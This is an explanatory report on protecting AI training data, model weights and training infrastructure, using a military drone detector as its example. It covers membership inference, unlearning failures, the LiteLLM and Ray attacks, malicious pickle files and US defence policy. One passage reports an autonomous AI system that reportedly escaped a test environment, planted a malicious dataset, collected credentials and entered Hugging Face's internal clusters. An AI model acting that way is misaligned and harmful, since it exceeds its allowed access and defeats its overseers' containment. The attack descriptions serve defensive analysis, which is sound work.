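To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker trains many reference models on similar data, typically half with the record and half without. Suppose the loss on a photograph averages 2.0 in models that trained on it and 2.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. If the target model's loss is 1.9 and both groups follow a bell curve, Λ is about 20, meaning this loss is 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. The chance that it was also depends on how many such photographs the training data included. A ratio of 20 implies a chance of about 95% if half of them were included, but only about 2% if one in 1,000 were.

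Attackers often convert a classifier's confidence p in the right answer to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes small differences near certainty easier to measure. For example, confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9.

Two rates describe how well the test works. The true positive rate is the share of records from the training data that it correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. If 10 of 1,000 suspect files were in the training data, a test with a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1% would find three of the ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so most of the files it flagged would not be from the training data. Researchers therefore look mainly at how many training records a method finds when they hold the false positive rate very low.

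The method remains weak on large language models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested it on models of up to one billion parameters, which required training many reference models at great expense. Under practical conditions, it ranked a random training record above a random outside record less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the target with different random numbers changed many of the verdicts on individual records. Today's leading models are far larger, and few attackers could afford to train dozens of copies of one.

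A small detector trained repeatedly on the same images is an easier target. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of the model's test loss to its training loss. The drone team already measures both, so it can estimate the risk without running the attack. A ratio well above one would be a reason to train for less time or use more varied images.

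### Harmless records that add up

Combining many pieces of data can expose a secret, even without AI. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria. One soldier's run revealed very little, but thousands of runs together traced the perimeter roads.

Under Executive Order 13526, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. For example, a maintenance report might say that one aircraft needs a pump and will be grounded for three weeks. With 200 such reports, a reader could work out how many aircraft can fly on a given day.

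People could always have done this by hand, but a chatbot does it in seconds for someone who may not realise that the answer is sensitive. If the chatbot searches stored reports, the system can check whether the user is allowed to open each one. That check does not help when the user is allowed to open all 200 and only the total is secret. If engineers instead train the model on the reports, the system has no separate documents to check, and everyone who can use the model can draw on all the reports.

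The Department of Defense recommends that system owners review an AI system's output, at least whenever its authorization comes up for renewal, and decide whether the system needs a higher category. Renewals can be years apart, but a store of documents can become sensitive within weeks, so it would be safer to repeat the review whenever the team adds a large new source of data.

### A classified file in an unclassified model

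Suppose engineers on an unclassified network adapt a chatbot using two million maintenance reports. Three months later, somebody discovers that one of the reports, six pages long, is secret and gives the distance at which a radar loses track of a certain aircraft.

After deleting the report from the folder, investigators still have to deal with other copies. The engineers probably made a cleaned copy and then a version split into tokens, and backups may hold all three. The report could also be in a test set, and its contents in saved conversations where the chatbot quoted it. The model's weights may also retain what it learned from the report, as may the intermediate versions that the cluster saved during training and any copies that other units downloaded and adapted. Investigators should keep one copy of the report on the secret network because they need it to test what the model learned.

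It is harder to decide whether the weights are now secret. The executive order requires people to carry over the classification when they restate secret information or produce it "in new form". If the chatbot gives the radar's range when asked, it has plainly produced the information in new form, and the weights that hold it need the same protection as the report. If nobody can get the range out of the chatbot, one could argue that the weights contain nothing secret. The order dates from 2009 and does not mention model weights. The Department of Defense says its AI security guide does not cover differences in classification, except to refer the most restricted intelligence work to existing policy.

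The second argument has some merit. A single page that appears once in the training data may leave no usable trace, and if every model trained on such a page had to be secret, one misplaced file could disable a system that thousands of people rely on. But its proponents would have to show that the information cannot be recovered. Until they do, the sensible course is to treat the weights as secret.

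Investigators can test this better than an outside attacker because they have both the report and the weights. They can directly calculate the probability that the model assigns to each passage, and compare it with the probability from a version trained without the report. Questioning the chatbot is much less reliable. If it produces a passage once in 10,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts would miss it about 90% of the time. Near-exact copies also matter, and *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how likely a model is to produce them. The radar's range is harder to test for than a passage, because it is a single number that the model could state in many sentences.

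Unlearning methods are meant to remove the report's influence without training the model again. Most adjust the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text while keeping other answers the same, but the information often remains in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models treated with methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of the knowledge that was supposed to be removed. When the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, four bits each, the figure rose to 83%. Engineers do this to fit a model onto a small computer in a vehicle or aircraft. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained treated models on some of the deleted facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other deleted facts, which could not be guessed from the first group.

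Unlearning therefore does not solve the problem, though it may reduce the risk while the engineers prepare a replacement. Training again without the report does remove its influence. That is practical here because the engineers can return to the original commercial chatbot and repeat only their own adaptation. If the report had been in the data for a model trained from scratch, they could restart from the last version saved before training reached the report, provided they had logged the order of the data. If the report came up 70% of the way through, they would have to repeat the remaining 30%.

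A new model trained without the secret report might still reveal the radar's range. If dozens of the unclassified reports mention when pilots dropped off the screen, a chatbot could work out the distance from those alone. Officials would then have to decide whether the other 1,999,999 reports should be classified as a collection.

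## Attacks on the software and machines that train and run models

Many programs and machines process a detector before it flies, and someone who controls one of them can often read, change or delete the AI data that passes through it. The drone engineers wrote little of this software. The Department of Defense guide warns that attackers can get in through a supplier's hardware, software, data or models. Some attackers would also need a second way into the system before they could use the tampered part.

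### From the image store to the aircraft

| Layer | Its job in the drone project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holds images, labels and weights | One stolen key may open everything |
| Labelling tool | Lets labellers draw boxes and pick vehicle types | Many outside accounts can change labels |
| Software packages | Supply ready-made training code | A new version may contain malicious code |
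| Downloaded model | Gives engineers a general detector to adapt | Opening the file may run a program |
| Job scheduler | Divides training among the cluster's machines | Anyone who can submit a job can run a program |
| Graphics processors | Do the arithmetic | Jobs that share a processor may affect each other |
| Serving interface | Takes in images and returns detections | Junk or costly requests can overload it |
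| Field device | Runs the detector on the aircraft | An opponent can capture it |

Everyday working practices tend to expose storage and labelling tools to attack. For example, an engineer might give a program the key to the whole image store because that is quicker than working out which folders it needs, and a colleague might later paste the key into a shared file. The labelling tool has to admit people from outside the military, so it is easier to reach than the cluster. NSA recommends using a database that only accepts additions, where feasible, and having whoever changes the data sign the new version. With such a database, someone who stole a labeller's password could still mark a tank as a truck but could not erase the original label.

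### Two attacks through LiteLLM

Attackers twice hid malicious code in LiteLLM in 2026. LiteLLM is a free package that connects programs to AI models, and users install it 15 to 20 million times a week. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the first attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On 24 March they uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The altered code searched each machine for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers.

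LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, passes on a lower count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate because it runs the index, and LiteLLM's own warning covers installations over a period of more than five hours. Neither download count measures the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

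PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Many users had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package installed it. According to Willison, of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the altered versions. The Department of Defense wants each model's security evidence to include a software bill of materials, which lists its components. With that list, the drone engineers could quickly check whether they had LiteLLM.

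PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package so that the installer rejects anything else. It also suggests a waiting period, in which the installer ignores any version newer than, for example, three days. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, but it would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises teams to exempt those.

The second attack began in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that the key led to three stolen access tokens and, on 21 October, a malicious release. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within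 about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run bundle, were not affected because the versions of its packages were set in advance. In October, the malicious version also reached the container registries. Digital signatures might not have helped, since they show who released a file, and LiteLLM's own release pipeline had published the malicious version.

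### The breach at Mercor

The March attack reached Mercor, which does much the same work as the drone project's labelling contractor. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim.

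In April, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. After a three-month investigation with outside specialists, Mercor (2026) reported that the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers use their own platforms for the work.

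Mercor said in June that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it since the breach. Two weeks later, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Both accounts could be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory. What the thieves took remains uncertain. The hackers had reason to exaggerate and Mercor had reason to minimize the breach, although Mercor's investigators had access to its systems.

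Mercor does not say whether anyone altered training data. A military customer would also need to know this, because a thief with a contractor's credentials may be able to change labels as well as copy them. Keeping the labelling on the customer's own platform, as many of Mercor's customers do, would limit what a breach at the contractor could reach.

### Files that run programs when someone opens them

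Many programmers save models with pickle, a standard Python tool. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Opening a malicious file may therefore run the attacker's program before the model processes any images. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this, because the weights could be good.

Safer formats such as safetensors store only a model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them, so the files contain no code to run. These formats do not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. Some models also come with separate program files, and a user who agrees to run those is again exposed to malicious code.

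*PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public model library, still used pickle. Restrictive loading software, which allows only approved functions, could not open 15% of those. In April 2025 the security company Protect AI, which scans the library, reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models, a little under 4% of about 1.4 million repositories. Counting every finding as an attack would overstate the danger, because a scanner may flag a harmless model that uses a risky function. Scanners can also miss malicious models.

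Processing a dataset can also run malicious code. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face's servers processed datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the system came from OpenAI, whose models had escaped a test environment.

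The drone engineers could reduce this risk by first opening every outside file on a separate machine that has no credentials and no network access to the cluster. They could then convert models to a safer format and datasets to plain images and labels.

### Clusters that accept anyone's jobs

Ray is free software that divides computing jobs among the machines in a cluster. Its developers designed it for networks where everyone is trusted, so anyone who could reach an unprotected dashboard could submit a job without logging in. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes criminals who used such dashboards to mine cryptocurrency, perhaps starting in September 2024.

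The criminals used Ray's scheduling to spread their program to every machine in a cluster. They limited it to about 60% of the processing power and gave it the name of an ordinary system process. On one cluster, Ray reported that the graphics processors were idle while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory was in use. The criminals often stopped legitimate jobs to free processors.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they reported an earlier campaign in 2024. They confirmed that only some were vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys that researchers had set up. Both work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks. In the 2024 campaign, attackers also stole credentials and data from running AI jobs. On the drone cluster, a job with that much access might copy the weights or alter the training code.

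Ray's maintainers dispute that the missing login is a flaw, since they tell users to keep Ray on a strictly controlled network. This design is reasonable for a laboratory where everyone is trusted, but many users ignore the advice and leave their servers exposed. GitLab's security advisory database recommends turning on token authentication, which makes users prove that they may use the cluster.

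A private network does not always protect Ray either. On 17 August 2026 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a different flaw in Ray and gave federal agencies three days to fix it or stop using the software, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Versions before 2.52.0 had weak protection against attacks through a web browser (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*). The security vendor GajShield notes that a malicious website or advertisement could use a developer's browser to reach Ray on a private network. An engineer who browsed the web from a workstation connected to the drone cluster could therefore put it at risk, even if the cluster were invisible from the internet.

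Several teams may share the same graphics processors. If the system does not clear a processor's memory between jobs, one team's program may be able to read another's leftover data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a program could also damage a model without permission to write to it. Reading certain memory cells on an Nvidia A6000 very rapidly flipped individual bits nearby, which lowered the accuracy of image-recognition models by up to 80 percentage points. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but slows the processor somewhat. Giving each sensitive project its own processors prevents the attack.

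### Lost data and wasted time

An attacker can delay the detector without understanding how it works. Someone with a storage administrator's password could delete the images, or encrypt them and demand a ransom. The length of the delay depends mostly on the backups. The estimates below use the drone example and assume a one-gigabit-per-second connection and a ten-day training run.

| What the engineers lose | With a usable backup | Without one |
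|---|---|---|
| The labels | 4 seconds of copying | 100 working days of labelling |
| Images and labels | 11 hours of copying | Several months of flights, then 100 working days of labelling |
| A training run on its ninth day | At most 6 hours of computing, if the cluster saves its progress every 6 hours | More than 8 days of computing |

Some images would be impossible to replace, such as pictures of a base that the opponent has since rebuilt. Backups fail if the attacker can delete them with the same password, so the engineers should keep at least one copy that no account on the network can change. They also need older versions, in case the attacker altered the data for weeks before deleting it.

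Restoring a system takes longer than copying the files, because staff must first remove the intruder. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, rebuilt its compromised servers and disclosed the attack in the same week. Mercor's investigation took about three months. The drone team could therefore have a working cluster within days and still not know whether its images were safe to train on. If the military owned the cluster, replacing it could take months, because staff would have to buy the processors, install them and get a new authorization. Renting a cluster is faster, but only from a cloud that the department has approved for data of that sensitivity.

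Attackers can also overload a system with inputs. The Department of Defense guide warns about "chaff", junk data sent to an AI system to influence its output. Suppose analysts can check 400 detections a day and an opponent sets out inflatable tanks that cause 4,000. The analysts then have ten days of work, and a real tank may be among the detections they have not yet checked. The detector has not technically failed, and faster computers would not help because the delay comes from the analysts' checking.

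Other attackers try to run up the system owner's bill. If a chatbot costs $10 per million tokens of output, a 500-token answer costs half a cent and a 50,000-token answer costs 50 cents. An attacker who used a stolen account to request 10,000 of the longer answers a day would cost its owner $5,000 a day. The guide adds that hostile queries can also make monitoring more expensive, for instance if the system sends every suspicious request to a second model or a person. Usage limits on each account control the cost, but they should allow for a headquarters that needs far more answers than usual during a crisis.

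### Aircraft that an opponent captures

Armed forces have to put some of their models on equipment that may end up in enemy territory, while companies can keep their best models in guarded buildings. Iran recovered a largely intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011. If an opponent recovered the drone in the example and the detector's weights were readable, it would have those weights and could take its time studying what the detector misses.

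Encryption protects the model weights on a drone that has lost power, provided the key is not stored with them. In flight, the computer needs both the weights and the key, so a tamper-resistant chip can make extraction slower and more expensive but cannot rule it out. The Department of Defense wants an intelligence assessment of whether an AI system gives its forces a technical advantage. If the system does, the department's policies on protecting critical technology and resisting tampering apply.

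A drone could erase its detector's weights after losing contact for ten minutes, but then an opponent with a radio jammer could disable the detector on every drone in the area. Erasing the weights only after several signs of capture, such as a lost link, an unplanned landing and an opened case, is safer. The force should still assume that the opponent has learned what the captured detector can do, and prepare a replacement. Each drone also needs its own network credentials, so staff can revoke those of a lost drone without grounding the others.

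Unreliable links make it harder to withdraw a bad model. If 60 drones each connect to the network once every two weeks, at different times, a correction takes a week on average to reach each drone and two weeks to reach the last one. Updates may travel on a memory card in the meantime. A drone can check an update's digital signature without a connection, but it must also refuse versions older than the one it has. Otherwise someone could reinstall an earlier detector that has a valid signature and a known fault.

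Weights can also be recovered from discarded equipment. NSA advises organisations to erase working drives before reusing or retiring them, by overwriting the data, clearing the storage blocks or destroying the encryption key. Destroying the key works only if the drive was encrypted from the start and nobody kept a copy of the key. A broken drive may not accept an erase command even though a laboratory could still read it, so the drone unit should physically destroy it rather than return it to the manufacturer under warranty.

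### What still enters an isolated network

The Marine Corps analyst was partly right to trust isolation from the internet, which would have stopped much of what happened in these incidents. The Ray attackers found their targets by searching the internet, and their mining programs had to contact outside servers to earn anything. The LiteLLM malware had to send the stolen credentials out of the network. Martin reports that LiteLLM told users who had installed the October version on an internet-connected computer to assume it had stolen their credentials.

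A saboteur doesn't need that connection. If the engineers copied an altered package onto the isolated cluster, its code could delete the images on a chosen date or slightly change the weights after each training run. Datasets and downloaded models can carry such code too. A one-way link, which lets data into a network but not out, helps keep secrets in but doesn't stop these attacks.

Isolation also slows repairs. A network that imports software once a month would have missed CISA's three-day deadline for Ray by weeks. The delay may be acceptable if only a few trusted people can reach the cluster, but until the repair arrives, any of them, or anyone using their accounts, could exploit a known flaw.

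People also carry files across the gap on memory sticks. In 2008 someone connected an infected memory stick to a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious program spread through unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed the breach two years later and attributed it to a foreign intelligence service. Memory sticks can also carry data out, including the detector's weights.

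The Department of Defense guide treats isolation as one option for a training network and separately calls for controls on whatever moves between environments, including manual and automated code reviews. For the drone team, that could mean a single import station where staff check hashes, open files on a disposable machine and record who approved each one. These checks would catch known malware and unexpected changes, but would probably miss a new attack inside a package that its users trusted, as happened with LiteLLM. The finished detector must leave the network to be used, so if such an attack had altered its weights, technicians would load the altered detector onto the aircraft.

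## Whether AI data needs different protection from other data

Locked package versions, a revoked key and a login page would have prevented much of the harm to users of LiteLLM and Ray, and none of these safeguards is specific to AI. If ordinary security works this well, an armed force may not need separate rules for AI data. Separate rules would cost contractors money and take small security teams' time, but relying on ordinary rules could leave an altered training set undetected.

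### The argument for using the same controls

The argument against separate rules is that standard controls protect information regardless of its subject. A login page keeps strangers away from drone images as well as payroll records. Images, labels and weights are files, and staff can encrypt, copy and restrict them like any others. The argument also holds that the failures found so far happened because these controls weren't applied. If these claims are true, the department should enforce its existing rules before writing new ones.

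DoD OIG took much the same view in 2020. It acknowledged that the department's security policies were not specific to AI, but wrote that "the requirements apply to all IT initiatives, including AI". It attributed the weaknesses at the military sites to the lack of any process for continually checking whether controls worked and what could happen where they were missing, a problem that a non-AI system such as payroll could also have.

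A more recent case also supports the third premise. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress, describes a widespread attack in February 2026 by someone with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. The Pentagon's auditors had found similar login weaknesses.

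However, these premises are weaker than they seem. The first is true of outsiders, but a login page doesn't control what an authorized labeller writes. The second is true but omits that training data and weights, like program code, determine what software does. The third depends on what the auditors looked for. They checked standard controls but not labels, so the problems they found were bound to be mostly missing standard controls.

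### Five claimed differences

The case for separate rules rests on five claimed differences between AI data and other data, each of which has a close counterpart in ordinary IT. In the table, a difference is one of degree if existing controls would work if staff applied them more strictly or to more files, and one of kind if staff need something those controls do not provide.

| Claimed difference | Nearest case in ordinary IT | Kind or degree |
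|---|---|---|
| Properly authorized data can do harm | A false payroll entry or a compromised software update | Degree |
| The harm appears long after the access | A logic bomb | Degree |
| A model keeps what it learned from a deleted file | A statistical database that leaks records | Partly kind |
| Ordinary training looks like bulk copying | A nightly backup | Degree |
| Repair means retraining instead of patching | Rebuilding programs after someone tampers with a compiler | Partly kind |

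### Authorized changes and delayed harm

A payroll clerk authorized to enter overtime can also enter false overtime. Organisations limit this by having a second person approve entries and by recording every change, and both methods would work for data labels. Authorized software updates can also do harm. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. SolarWinds had signed the updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

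A false label has wider effects than a false payroll entry, which overpays one person. A tank labelled as a truck can affect how the detector classifies future pictures, so in this respect the label is like a line of program code. Programmers commonly review each other's changes and keep every earlier version, and a labelling team could do the same. Review would catch less in labels than in code, though, because reviewers can often tell what a line of code will do by reading it but can't tell from a wrong label how it will affect the detector.

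Delayed harm also occurs in ordinary software. A logic bomb is code that does nothing until a certain date or event. David Tinley, a contract programmer for Siemens, hid date-triggered faults in spreadsheets he had built for the company. When the spreadsheets failed, Siemens called him in to repair them, unaware that he had caused the problem. He pleaded guilty in 2019.

A backdoored detector similarly stays dormant until its trigger appears. The delay is mostly a problem for record-keeping. If the labelling contractor deletes its logs after 90 days and the detector first flies ten months after someone altered an image, investigators will have no log of who did it. The contractor can solve this by keeping logs for longer, which requires more storage but no new kind of control.

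### What a model keeps after deletion

A statistical database answers questions about groups while keeping individual records hidden. Suppose a user asks a personnel database how many sick days a 40-person unit took and gets 212, then asks for the total without the unit's only major and gets 181. The difference, 31, is the number of sick days the major took. The user never opened the major's record, and deleting it now would not stop anyone who has both totals from working out the number.

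In 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith proposed a defence, now known as differential privacy, that adds random noise to results. A procedure M meets the standard at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A small ε means that no single record makes much difference to what the procedure is likely to produce. Engineers can also train models this way, with the weights as the result, usually under a slightly looser version of the rule. The rule limits the likelihood ratio Λ that attackers use in membership inference to e^ε. If ε is 1, Λ cannot exceed about 2.7, so an attacker could never reach the ratio of 20 in the earlier photograph example. The protection is weaker for repeated material. If the same paragraph is in ten reports, the limit for all ten together is e^10, or about 22,000.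 The noise also tends to make a model less accurate.

A method designed for databases can therefore limit what a model reveals, so models and databases differ only in degree in how they leak information through answers. Removing a record from a model is harder. If m is the average of n records and someone withdraws record x, the average of the others is (nm − x)/(n − 1). Nobody has an equally simple formula for a detector's weights, because each image affects what the model learns from later images. For the same reason, engineers may have to retrain a chatbot that has learned from a misplaced secret report. Ordinary disposal rules assume that staff can find and erase the file or database entry that holds the information, which they cannot do inside a set of weights.

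### Reading every image at once

If training goes through the drone images 50 times, a service account reads 250 terabytes, often overnight. That would look like theft on an office network. But a nightly backup also reads every file, and administrators allow for it by registering its account, schedule and destination.

They can do the same for training, though they will have to update the register more often, because data scientists start new runs whenever they have something to test. The Department of Defense requires a security agreement for connections between an AI system and systems outside its boundary. The agreement sets out how the systems interact, partly so that defenders don't mistake the AI system's activity for an attacker's.

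### Repair without a patch

Programmers usually fix a software fault by changing a few lines of code and sending users a patch. If the drone engineers find 100 altered labels, they can correct them in an hour, but that doesn't change the detector already trained on them. They then need to do another ten-day training run and test the detector again.

Ordinary software sometimes needs rebuilding too. A compiler is the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor when it built certain programs. Anyone who discovered they had used such a compiler would have to rebuild everything they had made with it. The time and cost of retraining an AI model therefore differ only in degree from those of rebuilding software.

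Engineers can check a repaired program by reading the changed lines or comparing it with a clean version built from the same source. A small repair to a detector is hard to trust because nobody can identify which weights hold the fault. Retraining may also change which mistakes unrelated to any tampering the detector makes, because the order of the images and the starting weights often vary between runs.

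Developers can make repairs faster by planning for them before training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each part and combining the models' answers. With ten parts, the drone engineers could remove an image by retraining one model, which would take about one day instead of ten. If the 100 altered images were spread across all ten parts, the engineers would have to retrain every model and would save no time. Each model would also be trained on fewer images, which could make the detector less accurate.

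Deletion and repair are both difficult because training blends all the records into one set of weights, and nobody can separate them afterwards. An armed force that already applies the standard controls would therefore also need to record which version of the data trained each model, keep a clean copy of the data and the means to retrain, and check the content of the data before training begins.

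### Authorized machines and assessed models

The Pentagon's 2025 guide applies the department's usual risk process to AI, but tells organisations to tailor it because AI systems have their own security needs. Its tables match threats to controls the department already uses. Many of the threats come from ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems. For training data and algorithms, the recommended controls include integrity checks, code review and supplier checks. Organisations decide which controls are appropriate and feasible. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in use, but organisations should use it in their annual reviews.

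The most distinctive part of this approach is that an official authorizes machines, while cybersecurity staff only assess models. In the drone example, the detector could "inherit" some of the aircraft computer's protections, such as its login rules. Staff would add evidence to the computer's file about who supplied the detector, how the engineers trained it, and the results of scans and tests. An assessor would review the file before the official made a decision.

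This suits models that change often, but the way it divides responsibility is a weakness. According to the Department of Defense, authorizing officials should consider a model's performance figures but are not responsible for its performance. A backdoor is a security problem that shows up only as bad performance on certain images. If the official leaves performance to the testers, and the testers look only for ordinary errors, nobody may look for sabotage.

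The guide reduces this risk by calling for rigorous, data-focused testing and warning that poor assessment of training data can let in backdoors. But it sets no common standard for how much evidence is enough, so engineers have to agree on that with each official. It also tells owners to define the conditions for retraining before a model enters service, which at least makes them plan for the kind of repair models need.

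In August 2025, NIST also proposed a series of control overlays for AI, which select controls from the standard catalogue and adjust them for particular kinds of system. The series covers generative assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. For the drone detector, an overlay could specify that an existing rule on checking software for unauthorized changes also covers labels and weights. This would help a security officer who knows the catalogue but has never trained a model. The Pentagon selects its controls through a separate list for national security systems, so military organisations would not have to follow NIST's overlays unless the Pentagon adopted them.

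### What Congress ordered

In section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, US Congress ordered a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover threats specific to AI, including malicious model files, tampering with models, data leakage, model extraction and supply-chain attacks. It must also cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and hostile instructions hidden in a model's input. Poisoning is not on the list, but the word "including" leaves the list open, and some poisoning would count as a supply-chain attack.

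Section 1513, on security rules for contractors, mentions data poisoning, insider threats, and the theft of AI systems or data. Congress told the department to draw on NIST's publications and extend its existing frameworks, including CMMC, as far as feasible. The strictest requirements for contractors should give protection similar to what national security systems get. Where feasible, any extra requirements for the most capable AI should be designed for all the department's software, with some parts specific to AI.

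Congress's approach fits fairly well, since AI differs from ordinary IT mostly in degree. However, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments seven months after the act became law, so a new rule on checking labels would depend mainly on contractors assessing themselves, at least for now.

Other parts of the act may fill some of the gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), one section creates a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and security. If the team used the framework to assign responsibility for finding backdoors, it could correct the guide's main weakness. Another section requires the director of the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

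### Deadlines and pending bills

The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the section 1512 policy was due by 16 June 2026, the same day as a progress update on section 1513. A report on the department's AI security practices, including gaps in its protection and the risks of unauthorized AI software, was due by 31 August. It is not publicly clear whether the department met these deadlines. Neither section requires publication, and the report and the update go to congressional committees.

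Some related work is public. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies signed that guidance on 31 August. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans that a senior official described in November. The section 1512 policy must cover training, among other subjects, but neither the guidance nor the training plans show that the full policy exists.

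A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a system for reporting AI incidents. Its definition of an incident covers AI systems that cause unintended harm, operate outside approved limits or seriously degrade a mission, as well as near misses. A detector that repeatedly mistook tanks for trucks could qualify even if nobody had broken into a network.

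This addresses a gap in ordinary incident reporting, which often starts from evidence of unauthorized access. Military staff and contractors could report problems in good faith without facing retaliation. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before the system went back into use. The definition fits theft less well, because the original detector still works normally after someone steals a copy of its weights.

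The full committee approved its bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A later text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. These tools look for sensitive data across an organisation's systems and show who can reach it, which would help the owner of the drone images find all the copies. The incident-reporting proposal was not yet law on 8 December, and will become law only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and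 the president signs.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bill, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, that would cover theft. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training, and report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would also have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill was still a proposal when the article appeared on 8 October.

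### Speed, cost and small contractors

Opponents of AI-specific rules can argue that they would slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. The House subcommittee's draft set a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. If a new test for backdoors took three weeks, nine days would remain for any work that staff couldn't do during the test.

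Small organisations have a further reason to object, since a team as small as the Army's in the 2020 audit might have less time to review logins if it also had to carry out new AI checks. An official at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency similarly feared that a single definition of AI could force contractors to meet every security standard, whatever the size of their project. He suggested a definition with several tiers.

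DoD OIG replied that organisations already adjust their controls to the risk, so the standards would reflect the scale and type of project. This is a good answer for military sites but less convincing for contractors, because SP 800-171 listed 110 requirements and a company needed the department's agreement to deviate from them.

Congress tried to meet these objections in section 1513. Requirements should, where practicable, be narrowly tailored to the technology and to each company's task, and the department must weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. For the drone contractor, a modest rule might require a second person to label 1% of the images independently. At 400 images a day, that would take one person 25 working days. The check would probably miss 100 carefully altered images but would expose large-scale tampering. The engineers who train the detector, rather than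 the contractor, would be responsible for testing for backdoors.

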